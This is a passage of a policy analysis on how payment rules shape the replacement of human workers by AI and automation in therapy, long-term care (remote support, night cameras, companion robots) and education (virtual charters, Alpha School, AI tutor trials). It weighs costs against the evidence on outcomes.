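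In *Symptom Trajectories and Attendance in Face-to-Face and Online Psychiatric Follow-Up*, patients with depression and anxiety attended 88.8% of online sessions and 76% of face-to-face ones. Convenience probably explains part of the difference, but the researchers did not record why people missed sessions, and some may have stopped coming because they felt better.

### What carries over to AI

Software is even more convenient than a video call because the patient needs no appointment. If people open it whenever they feel low, much of its use will probably be new, as with Ashwood's respiratory patients. If a clinic offers a course of AI therapy instead of a referral to a therapist, the Medicare figures are the better guide, and most of that use could replace human care.

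Payers are also likely to set limits once use grows. Ashwood's co-authors advised insurers to consider charging patients more for each call, according to *Study* in Becker's Hospital Review. Congress has ordered new billing codes or modifiers for telehealth that clinicians provide through online platforms, the law firm McGuireWoods reports. These will make such visits easier for Medicare to track.

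But limits are hard to impose on a service people already rely on. Congress has repeatedly postponed the in-person rule, and protests led CMS to delay its limits on remote monitoring, as Vaidya reported. In December 2026 the Drug Enforcement Administration issued its final rule on prescribing controlled drugs by telehealth, dropping a proposal that clinicians write half of their prescriptions for the most restricted medicines in person (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap*). A payer that wants to keep human contact in AI therapy would do better to require it from the start of coverage.

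The supply of clinicians limited telehealth but does not limit automated care. Payment parity also has a different effect when care is automated. When Medicare paid the full fee for a video session, therapists earned as much as they did in person, so they had little reason to resist video, and patients kept their therapists. An equal fee for an automated session would go to whoever supplied the software.

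### Should automated care earn the same fee?

Parity for AI would reverse the usual incentives. If an automated session cost the insurer as much as a therapist's, the insurer would have no financial reason to prefer it, but the clinic would have a strong one. In the clinic example, ten automated sessions at $110 each would net the clinic $1,060, compared with $300 for ten sessions with a therapist.

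Supporters of parity can argue that a payer should pay for recovery rather than hours of work. If a program treats depression as well as a therapist does, a lower fee may keep clinics from offering it even to patients who prefer it. High fees would also reward companies for developing better programs and paying for trials.

This case is weak when payment is by the session. Telehealth parity made sense largely because a clinician spends the same hour on video as in the office. Software doesn't take up that hour, so a clinic could add sessions almost without limit. Paying for them would also leave less money for other patients' care. Bettelheim and Owens point out that AI could leave Medicare paying rates based on doctors' labour for services that need much less of it. CMS appears to be moving away from such rates. Its November 2026 plan for clinical AI proposes payment by outcomes for uses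 such as managing chronic disease and preventing illness.

A payer that wants clinics to choose on clinical grounds could equalise the margin instead of the fee. If it paid $340 for a whole course with the app, which costs the clinic $40, the clinic would earn $300, the same as it earns with the therapist. The clinic would earn nothing extra by adding sessions, and the payer would spend $760 less than it does for the therapist. If a clinic has a waiting list and cannot hire, the payer could offer less, because the clinic would gain from any fee above $40 by giving the app to people on the list.

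## Long-term care: remote support, monitoring and companion robots

Much of what payers buy in long-term care is a worker's presence. A night worker in the home of a woman with an intellectual disability may spend most of the shift waiting in case she needs help. Sensors monitored by a remote worker can replace this for much less money, and payers in Ohio and Sweden are increasingly making the substitution. It sharply lowers the hourly price, but researchers have not shown that it lowers total spending. Some recipients gain privacy, and some may become lonelier.

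### How payers buy long-term care

Home care agencies usually earn an hourly fee, so when a sensor replaces a worker, the agency loses income and the payer keeps the saving. A clinic paid fee-for-service loses income in the same way when an app replaces a session. Nursing homes more often receive a fixed sum per resident per day. As under capitation, the home keeps whatever it saves on staff, though it must still meet any legal staffing minimum.

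Some rates fall between the two. The Ohio Administrative Code sets a base rate for the first 35 to 60 minutes of service in one home care programme, so the agency earns as much for 35 minutes as for an hour.

Capped budgets add to the pressure. Under the Ohio Administrative Code's *Home and community-based services waivers*, a county employee scores the needs of each person on the state's Individual Options programme, and the score determines the funding range for that person's services. Cheaper overnight support can leave more money for help during the day, so the recipient may benefit too. Swedish municipalities run elder care, and Ellegård and Persson (2026), in *Välfärdsteknik i äldreomsorgen*, cite an estimate that its share of national income would have to rise from 2.7% to 3.6% by 2040 just to maintain the present service.

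Payers can save more on staff than on any other cost. Staff account for 70–80% of what Swedish municipalities spend on home help. A municipality would have to cut everything else by a third to a half to reduce this spending by a tenth without spending less on staff. The Ohio Department of Developmental Disabilities' *Annual Report FY2025* puts the average care worker's wage at just over $17 an hour, about half of what the state pays an agency for an hour of one-to-one care. Hourly compensation was $21.65 in 2023, more than 60% of that rate.

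### Remote support in Ohio

Ohio pays for remote support through Medicaid programmes that help people with developmental disabilities live at home. Motion sensors, door alarms or cameras alert staff at a monitoring base, who can talk to the person through a two-way link. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Home and community-based services waivers* (2026) requires these staff to be awake and have no other duties while monitoring. A paid agency or an unpaid relative or friend must also be ready to go to the home if needed.

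The rule therefore replaces a person in the home with a person elsewhere, who may be responsible for several homes. It does not allow a fully automated service.

The state's price lists show the financial difference. The remote rates come from the Ohio Administrative Code's *Billing Unit, Service Codes, and Payment Rates for Remote Support* (2026). The in-person rates, which vary by county, come from the Ohio Administrative Code's *Billing Units, Service Codes, and Payment Rates for Homemaker/Personal Care* (2023). The last two columns assume one resident and eight hours of cover every night.

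| Night-time cover | Per hour | Per night | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency worker awake in the home | $32.36–34.68 | $259–277 | $94,500–101,300 |
| Agency worker in the home who may sleep | $22.12–23.72 | $177–190 | $64,600–69,300 |
| Remote support with paid backup | $14.12 | $113 | $41,200 |
| Remote support with unpaid backup | $9.48 | $76 | $27,700 |

At the lowest county rates, switching to remote support saves between about $23,000 and $67,000 a year. The saving is smallest when remote support with paid backup replaces a worker who may sleep, and paid call-outs would reduce it further. It is largest when remote support with unpaid backup replaces a worker who stays awake. Part of this larger saving comes from unpaid work, since the state pays $4.64 an hour less when the backup is a relative or neighbour who has agreed to respond at night without pay.

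Sharing a worker can save almost as much as remote support. When four housemates share one agency worker who stays awake all night, the state pays $10.51 an hour for each of them at the lowest rates, about a dollar more than for remote support for someone who lives alone. But living with housemates means giving up some privacy, and if the same four people shared remote support with unpaid backup, the state would pay $2.37 an hour for each.

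### A duty to consider technology first

Under Ohio's rule, remote support "should be explored prior to authorizing services that may be more intrusive", including in-person personal care. The person and their support team must also consider whether a simpler device would do, and whether remote support is enough to keep the person healthy and safe. Everyone living in the home, or their guardian, must consent in writing, and the care plan must cover what happens if the person asks to switch the equipment off.

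This is a duty to consider remote support, not to accept it. But the wording describes a worker's presence mainly as an intrusion, and the stated aim is to minimise "dependence on paid support staff". That suits a young man who wants to have his girlfriend over without a chaperone much better than it suits someone whose only regular company is the care worker.

The state has also set growth targets, which give officials a reason to recommend the service. Use of remote support grew by 40% in the 2023 financial year and 39% in the next, and the department then aimed for another 45% by June 2026. These targets count all users, without separating people who chose remote support over a worker from those who took it because no worker was available.

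Missouri has a similar policy. In *State Spotlight* (Stasio, Escudé and colleagues, 2025), a set of conference slides, Missouri officials compare a night shift that costs an agency $127,838 a year with remote support that costs one agency $54,902 and another $9,000. Uptake has been slow despite savings like these. Missouri wanted 1,658 people to have supportive technology in their care plans by the end of 2021, but had reached only 1,500 by August 2025.

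Adoption is slow in much of the country. Friedman's *Remote Supports for People with IDD in HCBS* found that ten states offered stand-alone remote support in the 2021 financial year, to just over 3,000 people. Fewer than 1% of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in Medicaid home care programmes were expected to receive it. The states' most common reasons for offering it were independence, health and welfare, and replacing or reducing in-person services.

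*Expanding the Use of Remote Supports* (Tanis, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) presents a working group's case for faster adoption. The group, made up of researchers and advocates, blames the slow uptake on poor training, confusing funding rules and a reluctance to let disabled people take risks. SafeInHome, which sells remote support, funded the report. Agencies also have a financial reason to hesitate, since an hour of remote support brings in less than half as much as an hour with a worker awake in the home.

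### What happened to costs and to people

Supporters often calculate savings by assuming that every remote hour replaces an hour with a worker. A presentation hosted by Stetson University (2025) gives the example of a person who needs 128 hours of paid cover a week, where moving 82 of those hours to remote support saves $88,868 a year before equipment costs of $5,000 to $10,000.

*Remote Support Services* (Tassé and Wagner, 2025), the best available study of outcomes, compared 214 adults in Ohio who had either remote support alongside their regular services or regular services only. Remote support cost less per hour, but the total annual costs of people who used it were sometimes higher, especially when they combined it with in-person care.

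The break-even formula for telehealth shows how this can happen. At the lowest county rates, remote support with unpaid backup saves money only if more than about 29% of its hours replace hours that an awake worker would have covered. If the backup is paid and the worker could have slept, the threshold is 64%. If the remaining hours cover times when the person used to be alone, the state is paying for more safety rather than saving money. People with remote support may also have had greater needs to begin with.

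The two groups had similar outcomes in most areas of life. People with remote support tended to have more friends and to belong to more groups, and more of them had a best friend. But they felt lonely more often, and some faced more rules about visitors.

People using remote support may see friends more often because no worker is hovering, and still feel lonely when they are home alone. But the study did not randomly assign anyone, so people who already had active social lives may have been more willing to try remote support. The Nisonger Center's *Using Remote Support Services Technologies to Enhance Independent Living* sets out the original plan for the study, which was to recruit people who had used the service for at least a year. This would leave out anyone who tried it and soon gave up. The plan was also to draw the comparison group from a 2021–22 survey, conducted when the pandemic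 was still limiting many people's social lives.

Staff shortages are the strongest argument for remote support. In some states, almost half of care workers leave their jobs each year, and a sensor is better than an unfilled shift. But shortages are partly a result of what the payer offers workers. Ohio also budgeted $1.3 billion to raise care workers' pay, which had averaged $11.12 an hour when the governor took office in 2019. The department says many agencies then reported being fully staffed for the first time in years.

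### Night cameras in Sweden

Swedish municipalities use cameras to replace some night visits by home-help staff to older people. According to the case study in *Supporting and Studying Organizational Change for Introducing Welfare Technologies*, the camera usually stands in the bedroom and switches on a few times a night, at times agreed with the user, while staff watch on a screen in their office. Nationally, the number of home-help users with a camera rose from 382 in 2016 to 4,382 in 2025.

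The savings come largely from travel. *Välfärdsteknikens påverkan på kvalitet och resurseffektivitet* (2025), a study by Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen), examined three municipalities that used more technology than average. Night staff in one of them said a single camera had saved 160 kilometres of driving every night. Renting a camera cost 1,000 to 1,800 kronor a month. The agency concluded that cameras took fewer resources than visits in all three municipalities, which mostly used the freed time to serve more people with the same staff.

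Those savings are hard to find in municipal accounts. Ellegård and Persson divided 282 municipalities into low, medium and high users of four technologies: night cameras, passive alarms such as bed and door sensors, GPS alarms and daytime video support. They compared changes in home-help costs per older resident between 2016 and 2023, adjusting for population, the number of home-help users and the local tax base. Costs rose 2% more in high-use municipalities than in low-use ones, but the margin of error runs from about 6% lower to 10% higher.

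The comparison could easily miss a real saving, because few people have the equipment. Even in the high-use group, only 5.9% of home-help users had a night camera, so if each camera cut its user's costs by a tenth, the municipality's total would fall by 0.6%. The saving of 1.4 billion kronor a year that Sweden's association of local authorities once expected from night cameras is therefore still a projection.

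Recorded falls among residents aged 80 or over rose more in municipalities that used more technology than in those that used little, by about half a fall per 100 residents, against an average of about ten. This difference is barely distinguishable from chance. The difference in falls that led to a hospital stay was smaller, and it weakened or disappeared in some alternative analyses.

These figures do not show that cameras cause falls. Sensors may detect falls that nobody would have noticed, or help staff identify a fall as the cause of an injury. People may also take more risks because they feel safer. A person with a GPS alarm in Lund told a newspaper that it had given them the courage to go out, because someone would come and pick them up if they fell. That person might fall more often and still have a better life.

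The possibility of extra falls still matters to the payer, because a serious fall leads to an estimated 322 additional hours of home help in the following year. If a camera saves half an hour of staff time a night (an invented figure), one extra serious fall would cancel nearly two years of savings.

Other research is largely inconclusive. Ellegård and Persson report that a 2021 systematic review of night-time monitoring found only five eligible studies, with few effects and serious weaknesses in method. That review, *Nocturnal digital surveillance in aged populations*, lists plausible benefits such as less disturbed sleep and quicker discovery of accidents that happen between visits.

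The three-municipality study found that cameras could make care better or worse. Some users slept better, felt more independent and preferred a brief look through a camera to a stranger in the bedroom. Others felt less safe or disliked being watched. Socialstyrelsen warns that cameras and medicine dispensers can increase involuntary loneliness. A home-help worker said the social contact during medicine visits mattered as much as the medicine, because some people have nobody else. Remote care can also give relatives more to do, since they may have to notice when a person's needs change.

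Socialstyrelsen would let each person choose between a camera and a visit. It expects a municipality that offers both to do better than one that offers only visits or only technology. Växjö kommun's *Information om arbete med 'digitalt först'* (2026) describes a firmer "digital first" policy, which presents the camera as the option for people who need only supervision at night. The document also argues that medicine dispensers let staff spend their time on care that requires physical presence, which is true only if the municipality keeps the saved hours in its care budget.

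### PARO and the plush toy

Care homes have mostly used companion robots to fill time when residents had no company. PARO is a furry robot seal that moves and makes sounds in response to touch and voice. Moyle and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, tested it with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned whole homes to PARO, to the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or to usual care. Residents in the first two groups spent 15 minutes alone with the seal three times a week for ten weeks.

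In video recordings, residents given PARO, a robotic seal, looked at it more and talked more than those given a plush version. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents in usual care. However, the three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. The robotics made people more engaged, but a soft toy provided much of the remaining benefit.

Mervin and colleagues (2018) calculated the costs from the same trial. PARO cost about A$50 more per resident than usual care, and the plush toy cost about A$37 more. Each point of improvement on the agitation questionnaire cost A$13.01 with PARO and A$12.85 with the toy. These ratios are very uncertain because the groups' agitation scores did not differ significantly, and a home with little money could reasonably buy the toy.

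The trial had no group in which a person sat with the resident for those 15 minutes, so it doesn't support cutting an activity worker's hours. Those visits would take seven and a half hours per resident over ten weeks, or $225 at an illustrative wage of $30 an hour. Either seal would look inexpensive by comparison.

### ElliQ and automated check-in calls

In 2022 the New York State Office for the Aging announced that it would place ElliQ, a talking companion made by Intuition Robotics, in the homes of more than 800 older people. ElliQ combines a small tabletop robot with a screen. It starts conversations, gives reminders and suggests activities without waiting for a command. A year later the state reported that users interacted with it more than 30 times a day and that it had achieved a "95% reduction in loneliness".

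That figure is weak evidence that ElliQ reduces loneliness. The rollout had no control group, so some or all of the improvement could be due to regression to the mean or the attention that came with enrolment. The figure is also ambiguous. If it means that 95% of users said the device helped, some of them may have felt only slightly less lonely. If it means that users' average loneliness fell by 95%, ElliQ would have come close to curing loneliness, which no other treatment has done.

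The agency has adopted ElliQ and other technologies in partnership with companies. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, describes a state report on 18 such products, including their target populations and outcomes. Because the agency is reviewing its own partnerships, it has some reason to present them favourably. A better test would offer ElliQ to a random half of applicants immediately and to the rest six months later, ask both groups about loneliness, and count their human visits and calls.

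South Korean local authorities have used automated telephone calls, which are cheaper. CareCall, developed by the technology company Naver, rings people who live alone and uses a large language model to chat with them about their meals, sleep and health. Staff then check the calls for signs of trouble. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo et al., 2023) drew on interviews and group observations with 34 users, staff and developers, and found that the calls eased loneliness and reduced the workload of public health staff.

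The second finding shows how automated check-in calls can replace human ones. If an official used to ring 50 people every week, the software may take over most of those calls, with the official following up only the worrying ones. A lonely person whose health is stable would then talk to the software every week and hardly ever to the official. If nobody rang before, the software's calls reach people who had no contact at all.

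### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japanese nursing homes offer evidence that care technology does not always reduce staff. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied homes that use lifting and mobility aids, bed sensors and other monitoring equipment, all of which they count as robots. They used differences in robot subsidies between prefectures to separate the effect of adoption from other differences between homes. Adoption increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier to keep staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, which the economists interpret as a sign of lighter duties.

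A later study followed homes over time. According to Ellegård and Persson's summary, homes tended to employ more staff after they adopted technology, and staff spent more time on tasks that are hard to automate. Monitoring equipment was associated with fewer falls at night, but equipment that helped residents move about was associated with more falls. The study's staffing figures alone do not prove that robots create jobs, because homes that were expanding may have bought robots and hired staff at the same time.

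How Japan pays for care probably helps explain the result. Nursing homes there are short of workers and must meet staffing minimums, so they can cut few staff and have a strong reason to make the work less exhausting. The subsidies paid for equipment that staff use beside the resident. In Ohio, by contrast, the payer buys remote support instead of an hour of care, so it stops paying for that hour as soon as the service starts.

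### Privacy and company

Many people want less human presence at home. A night visit can wake someone who sleeps badly, and a worker in the living room makes it hard to have a private life. In an earlier study that Tassé and Wagner describe, almost everyone who had tried remote support said they would recommend it, though they were probably more favourable to it than people who had refused it.

*‘If I Don’t Have My Support Worker in the Room…’* surveyed 35 young Swedish adults with autism or ADHD and 64 support workers about remote help with daily living, and found that the young adults were more hesitant. Their concerns included misunderstandings and too little social and emotional contact. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that objections to remote care don't come only from staff worried about their jobs.

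A sleeping night worker gives the widower very little company, and a visit at three in the morning may give him none. If he loses those and keeps the morning visit, he may be glad of the change. The loss is much greater if the municipality also replaces the morning visit with a medicine dispenser and a video call. Each replacement can pass a separate assessment of his needs, but together they can leave him with no visitors from Monday to Friday. A payer would notice this only if it counted his remaining human visits or asked him about company, a question some social care questionnaires include.

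The savings could also pay for human company while the person is awake. At Ohio's lowest rates, using remote support with paid backup instead of a worker who is allowed to sleep saves $64 a night. That would buy almost two hours of one-to-one help, for a walk or a meal with someone the person knows. The state would spend no more than before, apart from any emergency call-outs. Ohio's rule leaves this decision to the person's support team and does not require the team to spend any of the savings on human contact.

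## Education: funding per pupil, virtual schools and AI tutors

Most school systems pay a school a fixed sum for each pupil it enrols and largely let it decide how many teachers to hire. As under capitation, a school that cuts teacher hours keeps the money it saves. American online schools have worked this way for years, with few teachers and, on average, poor results. AI tutors have done much better in trials, but most of those trials were short and kept a teacher or human tutor involved.

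### What a school keeps

Suppose a school receives $10,000 a year for each of its 400 pupils (all figures are invented). A teacher costs $80,000, or $4,000 per pupil in classes of 20. If software at $300 per pupil makes classes of 40 workable, the school's saving per pupil is

*S*/*n*₁ − *S*/*n*₂ − *p* = $4,000 − $2,000 − $300 = $1,700

where *S* is the cost of a teacher, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the class sizes before and after, and *p* is the price of the software. Across the school that comes to $680,000 a year. If the school buys the same software to help its teachers and keeps classes at 20, it is $300 per pupil worse off. A fixed grant rewards the school for replacing teachers, but pays nothing extra for supporting them unless better results attract more pupils.

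A public school cannot pay out the $680,000 as profit and may well spend it on counsellors or music lessons, whereas a privately run school can more easily pass it to a management company or software supplier.

Parents can limit this by withdrawing their children, since the grant goes with the child. If about 70 of the 400 pupils left and the school's other costs stayed the same, the lost grants would cancel out the saving. Baumol noted that many parents also regard small classes as a sign of quality, so a school that doubled its class sizes would have to justify the change to them. Parents can't judge online schools in the same way, because there is no visible classroom.

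### Virtual charter schools

A charter school is publicly funded but run independently under a contract with a public authority. Virtual charter schools teach entirely online. The research firm Mathematica found that they had 30 pupils per teacher, compared with 20 in other charter schools and 17 in public schools.

Mathematica's *Inside Online Charter Schools* found that pupils at these schools had less live contact with teachers in a week than pupils in conventional schools have in a day, and that a third of the schools offered only self-paced study. Principals named keeping pupils engaged as their greatest challenge almost three times as often as any other problem. At elementary level, 78% of the schools expected parents to take an active part in teaching. The grant does not pay parents for this work, and the Ohio neighbour who agrees to respond at night is also unpaid.

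Pennsylvania's online charters receive about a billion dollars a year in public tuition money, spend an estimated $17 million on marketing and hold large cash reserves, according to Gettysburg Connection's *AI charter proposal invigorates school choice debate*. Schools have a financial reason to advertise when each new pupil brings a full grant but needs less than a full share of a teacher's time.

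A 2015 study by CREDO, a research centre at Stanford University, compared pupils at 158 virtual charter schools with similar pupils in ordinary public schools over four years. It covered 17 states and Washington, D.C. (Next Steps Blog's *Study finds grim results for virtual charter schools*). Online pupils learned the equivalent of 72 fewer days a year in reading and 180 fewer in maths (the Fordham Institute's *Virtual charter school students are not learning nearly enough*). An American school year is about 180 days, so the maths figure, taken literally, means that they learned no maths.

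CREDO's conversion of test scores into days of schooling is rough. It counts 0.01 of a standard deviation as 7.2 days, so the gaps were 0.10 standard deviations in reading and 0.25 in maths. A gap of 0.25 is large, but young children normally gain much more than that in a year and teenagers often gain less, so the same gap represents different amounts of schooling at different ages.

Of 21 networks of online schools, 20 had negative results in reading and 20 in maths, according to NACSA, the association of bodies that approve charter schools. Hispanic pupils lost 209 days of learning in maths. Education Week (2015) reported that online schools in Georgia and Wisconsin did better than those in other states.

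These figures are hard to interpret mainly because pupils who enrol in online schools may differ from those who don't. Online pupils were more often white, and very few were still learning English. CREDO accounted for this by matching pupils on earlier test scores and background, but it could not match them on their reasons for leaving their old school. A girl who moves online because she is ill or being bullied may do worse than her match wherever she studies. But families who choose an unusual school may be more involved than average, which would make the online schools look better than they are. The largest commercial operator objected that CREDO had used old data and a questionable method.

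Pupils spent an average of two years in an online charter school, and 22% eventually returned to a traditional public school, according to a summary of CREDO's study by Ravitch (2015), a critic of charter schools. The study also found that pupils made weaker progress where schools left more of the teaching to parents.

CREDO's next national study, in 2023, found smaller gaps for online charter pupils, of 58 days in reading and 124 in maths. Even Unbound Academy, a company that wanted to open such schools, acknowledged in its *2024 Charter School Application* to Arkansas that academic growth in fully virtual schools had "not kept pace with brick-and-mortar counterparts".

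These results do not isolate the effect of having fewer teachers, because an online pupil also loses classmates, a timetable and an adult in the room. Mathematica (2015) wrote that keeping pupils engaged is hard in any online school and that lean staffing may make it harder.

### Alpha School and Unbound Academy

Alpha School, a chain of private schools founded in Austin, Texas, uses software for academic teaching. Pupils spend about two hours a day on adaptive apps and the rest of the day in workshops on subjects such as public speaking. Adults called guides motivate pupils but do not plan lessons or grade homework, according to Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*. Randolph (2026), in *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, reports that most campuses charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year and that the company planned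 to have about 50 campuses by autumn 2026.

Alpha's early customers were mostly wealthy, whereas Pugh had feared that poorer people would get the machines first. But the prices those customers paid also bought a good deal of adult attention.

Alpha advertises that its pupils learn twice as fast as their peers. Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, explains that Alpha calculates such figures by dividing a pupil's gain on MAP Growth, a standardised test, by the gain predicted for a typical pupil with the same starting score. A strong ninth-grade reader is expected to gain only 0.23 points between autumn and spring. If she gains two points, which is within ordinary random variation, she has grown about nine times as fast as expected. Averaging her with a classmate who grew at the normal rate gives "5x" growth. Alpha also gives pupils large prizes for doing well on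 the tests.

Arshad reports that, in Alpha's internal data, 42% of pupils met the target of double growth in both maths and reading. That would be impressive if the measure were sound, since the typical pupil nationally only makes the predicted gain. Among pupils who started in the bottom half nationally in maths, 37% met the maths target by winter. But Alpha chooses its pupils. According to Meyer in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, Alpha asks in its application for children "functioning within a typical range of ability and independence" and excludes anyone suspended or expelled from another school.

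Unbound Academy is a better test because it uses the same model in a free, publicly funded online school that must accept any eligible child. Arizona's charter board approved it in December 2024 by four votes to three (McKay, in *No Teachers, Just AI*), for up to 200 pupils at first. Meyer, who has ties to the education company Amplify, found the first year's state test results in slides prepared for Unbound's board:

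| Share of pupils proficient | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline in the charter application | 34% | 40% |
| Unbound's first-year target | 60% | 65% |
| Unbound's result | 10% | 28% |
| Arizona average | 34% | 42% |

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 24 points in maths, even if only 100 pupils took the test. But Unbound's pupils may have arrived far behind, and the table does not show how much each learned during the year. A new school's first year is also often its worst. The results don't support the claim that the software would do for ordinary pupils what Alpha says it does for selected ones, but they also don't show that the same children would have learned more elsewhere.

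At least nine states have refused applications for charter schools based on Alpha's model, according to *Texas Rejected an AI-Driven School’s Bid to Open a Charter* (Churchill, 2026). North Carolina refused one in September 2024, after a board member said that two hours was "not nearly enough" for the required subjects. Pennsylvania followed in January 2025. Its education department called the teaching model untested and found that Unbound had "provided no evidence of sustainable support", according to Chalkbeat's *Pennsylvania denies AI cyber charter school application* (2025).

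The Pennsylvania plan shows that money saved on teachers can go to a school's suppliers. Unbound intended to pay 2Hr Learning, its software supplier, $2.75 million in the first year and a related company $300,000 for financial services, according to The Keystone's *Proposed AI-powered cyber charter school draws criticism as approval deadline nears*. In Unbound Academy's *New Charter School Proposal Application* to Utah, three of the five directors had links to 2Hr Learning, though the school promised a majority of unaffiliated directors by the end of 2024. A school has little reason to bargain over the price when its directors have links to the supplier.

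Texas also rejected a charter in 2025. A different state agency then admitted most of Alpha's private campuses in Texas to a new voucher programme that helps pay private school fees. The schools did not have to meet state curriculum standards or show that the model worked. "That wasn't relevant," a spokesperson told Churchill. The voucher programme leaves parents to make most of the judgement that a charter board would make before a school received public money, and they have Alpha's growth figures to base it on.

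Public schools are also buying the software directly. More than 2,600 of their pupils in Texas and South Carolina use it, and Houston is trying it at two schools. According to Arshad, Houston's superintendent said pupils spent more time on the apps than planned, which left less time for other activities.

### AI beside a tutor, and AI instead of one

Stanford researchers led by Rose Wang tested AI as an assistant to human tutors in *Tutor CoPilot* (2024). The trial involved 900 online tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren. Half the tutors could press a button for suggestions on what to say next, such as a guiding question, and decide whether to use them. Their pupils mastered 66% of topics, compared with 62% for the other tutors' pupils, and the gain was 9 percentage points among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year, and every child still had a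 human tutor.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in England in which an AI drafted the messages in typed maths lessons and a human tutor checked each one before a pupil saw it. These pupils then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had chatted with a human tutor working without AI. The trial had only 165 pupils in five schools, too few to establish the size of the difference precisely. If tutors mostly approve the drafts unchanged, one tutor could supervise many more pupils, which would give a school with a fixed grant a reason to try it.

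*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) describes a trial in Nigeria run by a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone. Secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot to practise English in teacher-guided sessions after school for six weeks. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations more than those of pupils who were not offered the programme. The trial measured the combined effect of AI, a teacher and extra hours, so it provides good evidence for adding such sessions but none for holding them without the teacher.

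*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of AI with human tutors in 2026, tested AI tutors that worked without a human. It recruited students mostly aged 18 to 23 and gave them practice tests for the GRE, a graduate school admission exam. The students then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors by typed chat, with an expert human tutor by video, or watching unrelated videos. The analysis covered 2,383 people.

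AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. The gain with AI was 0.58 points smaller than with a human tutor (90% confidence interval 2.18 smaller to 1.03 larger). The whole interval fell within the 4.09-point difference that the researchers had set as the limit for equivalence. They also established equivalence for the maths section alone, but not for the verbal section, where students with human tutors had the highest average gain. After accounting for students who shared a tutor, the statistical test had fewer than two effective degrees of freedom, which suggests that the overall result depends heavily on a few tutors.

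One AI tutor cost half a cent for each point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor at $75 an hour. These figures include the whole rise between the two tests, but people who watched videos also gained some points. Counting only the human tutors' advantage over the videos, about 6.7 points, they cost about $11 per extra point, and the AI tutor is still hundreds of times cheaper.

An hour of exam practice is one of the most favorable settings for replacing a person. The students were adults, knew what they wanted to learn and had agreed to take part. Online charter schools struggled mainly because children stopped doing the work, a problem that cannot show up in a single session.

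In a 2025 trial in an introductory physics course at Harvard, students who used an AI tutor designed by their professors had more than twice the median learning gain of those in an active-learning class, Randolph reports. Kelly Miller, one of the professors, uses AI to cover the basics so that she can spend her time with students on harder work. Without a relationship between teacher and student, she asked, "what's the point?" A school with a fixed grant can also use the time saved to improve human teaching, but it does not have to.

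The English government announced a plan in January 2026 for AI tutoring tools that could reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year, in the three school years up to age 16. It wants the tools available to schools by the end of 2027 and presents them as a complement to teachers. The government stopped subsidising human tutoring through the National Tutoring Programme in 2024, so many of these pupils now have no tutor to replace. The plan therefore extends help to pupils who lacked it in 2026, although the tools may take the place of human tutoring that the government still subsidised in 2023.

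### Years of learning per dollar

Education has a rough counterpart to the QALY. The learning-adjusted year of schooling, which Deon Filmer and colleagues at the World Bank developed, multiplies time in school by how much pupils learn there:

learning-adjusted years = years of schooling × (average test score / benchmark score)

The World Bank's Human Capital Index adjusts years of schooling by test scores, using a benchmark of 625 on an international scale. If children in a country spend ten years in school and score 400 on average, their schooling counts as 6.4 learning-adjusted years. Test scores weight years of schooling as utility weights years of life in a QALY, so a friendship, a good choir or a teacher who notices that a boy has stopped eating lunch counts only if it raises the score.

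Noam Angrist and colleagues treat a gain of 0.8 standard deviations as one year of high-quality schooling when they compare programmes. By that measure, the Nigerian gain of 0.23 standard deviations equals about 0.29 of a year. On CREDO's scale it would be 166 days, almost a full American school year. The World Bank team compared the programme's gains with normal progress in Nigeria and estimated one and a half to two years. A funder should check how each supplier defines a year of schooling before comparing prices.

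Ranking programmes by learning gained per $100 strongly favours software. Suppose an AI tutor costs $20 per pupil and raises scores by 0.10 standard deviations, while a human tutor costs $1,000 and raises them by 0.30 (invented figures). The AI tutor yields 0.63 learning-adjusted years per $100, about seventeen times the human tutor's 0.038, although each of its pupils learns a third as much.

A funder can use the ranking to decide what to buy first, but not how to spend the rest of the money. With $500,000 for 1,000 pupils, AI tutoring for everyone costs $20,000. The other $480,000 could move 489 of those pupils from the AI tutor to a human one, at an extra $980 each, and each would gain another quarter of a learning-adjusted year. The funder should ask, as NICE does about incremental cost, what else would produce more learning for $980 a pupil. School funders have no agreed threshold for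 answering that question, so a ranking by average cost can easily become an argument for buying only AI tutoring.

### What test scores miss

In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), the economist Kirabo Jackson measured some of what good teachers do besides raise test scores. Using records of more than half a million ninth-grade pupils in North Carolina, he estimated each teacher's effect on test scores and, separately, on an index of absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils moved up to the next grade on time. He predicted each teacher's effect from their pupils in other years so that a single unusual class wouldn't distort the results.

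Teachers' effects on behaviour and on test scores were only weakly related, so many teachers who improved pupils' behaviour were unremarkable at raising scores. Teachers' effects on behaviour predicted pupils' later outcomes much better than their effects on scores did. A teacher one standard deviation above average at improving behaviour raised the share of pupils who finished high school by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 points for a teacher equally far above average at raising test scores. Using both measures rather than test scores alone more than doubled the variation in teachers' long-term effects that Jackson could predict.

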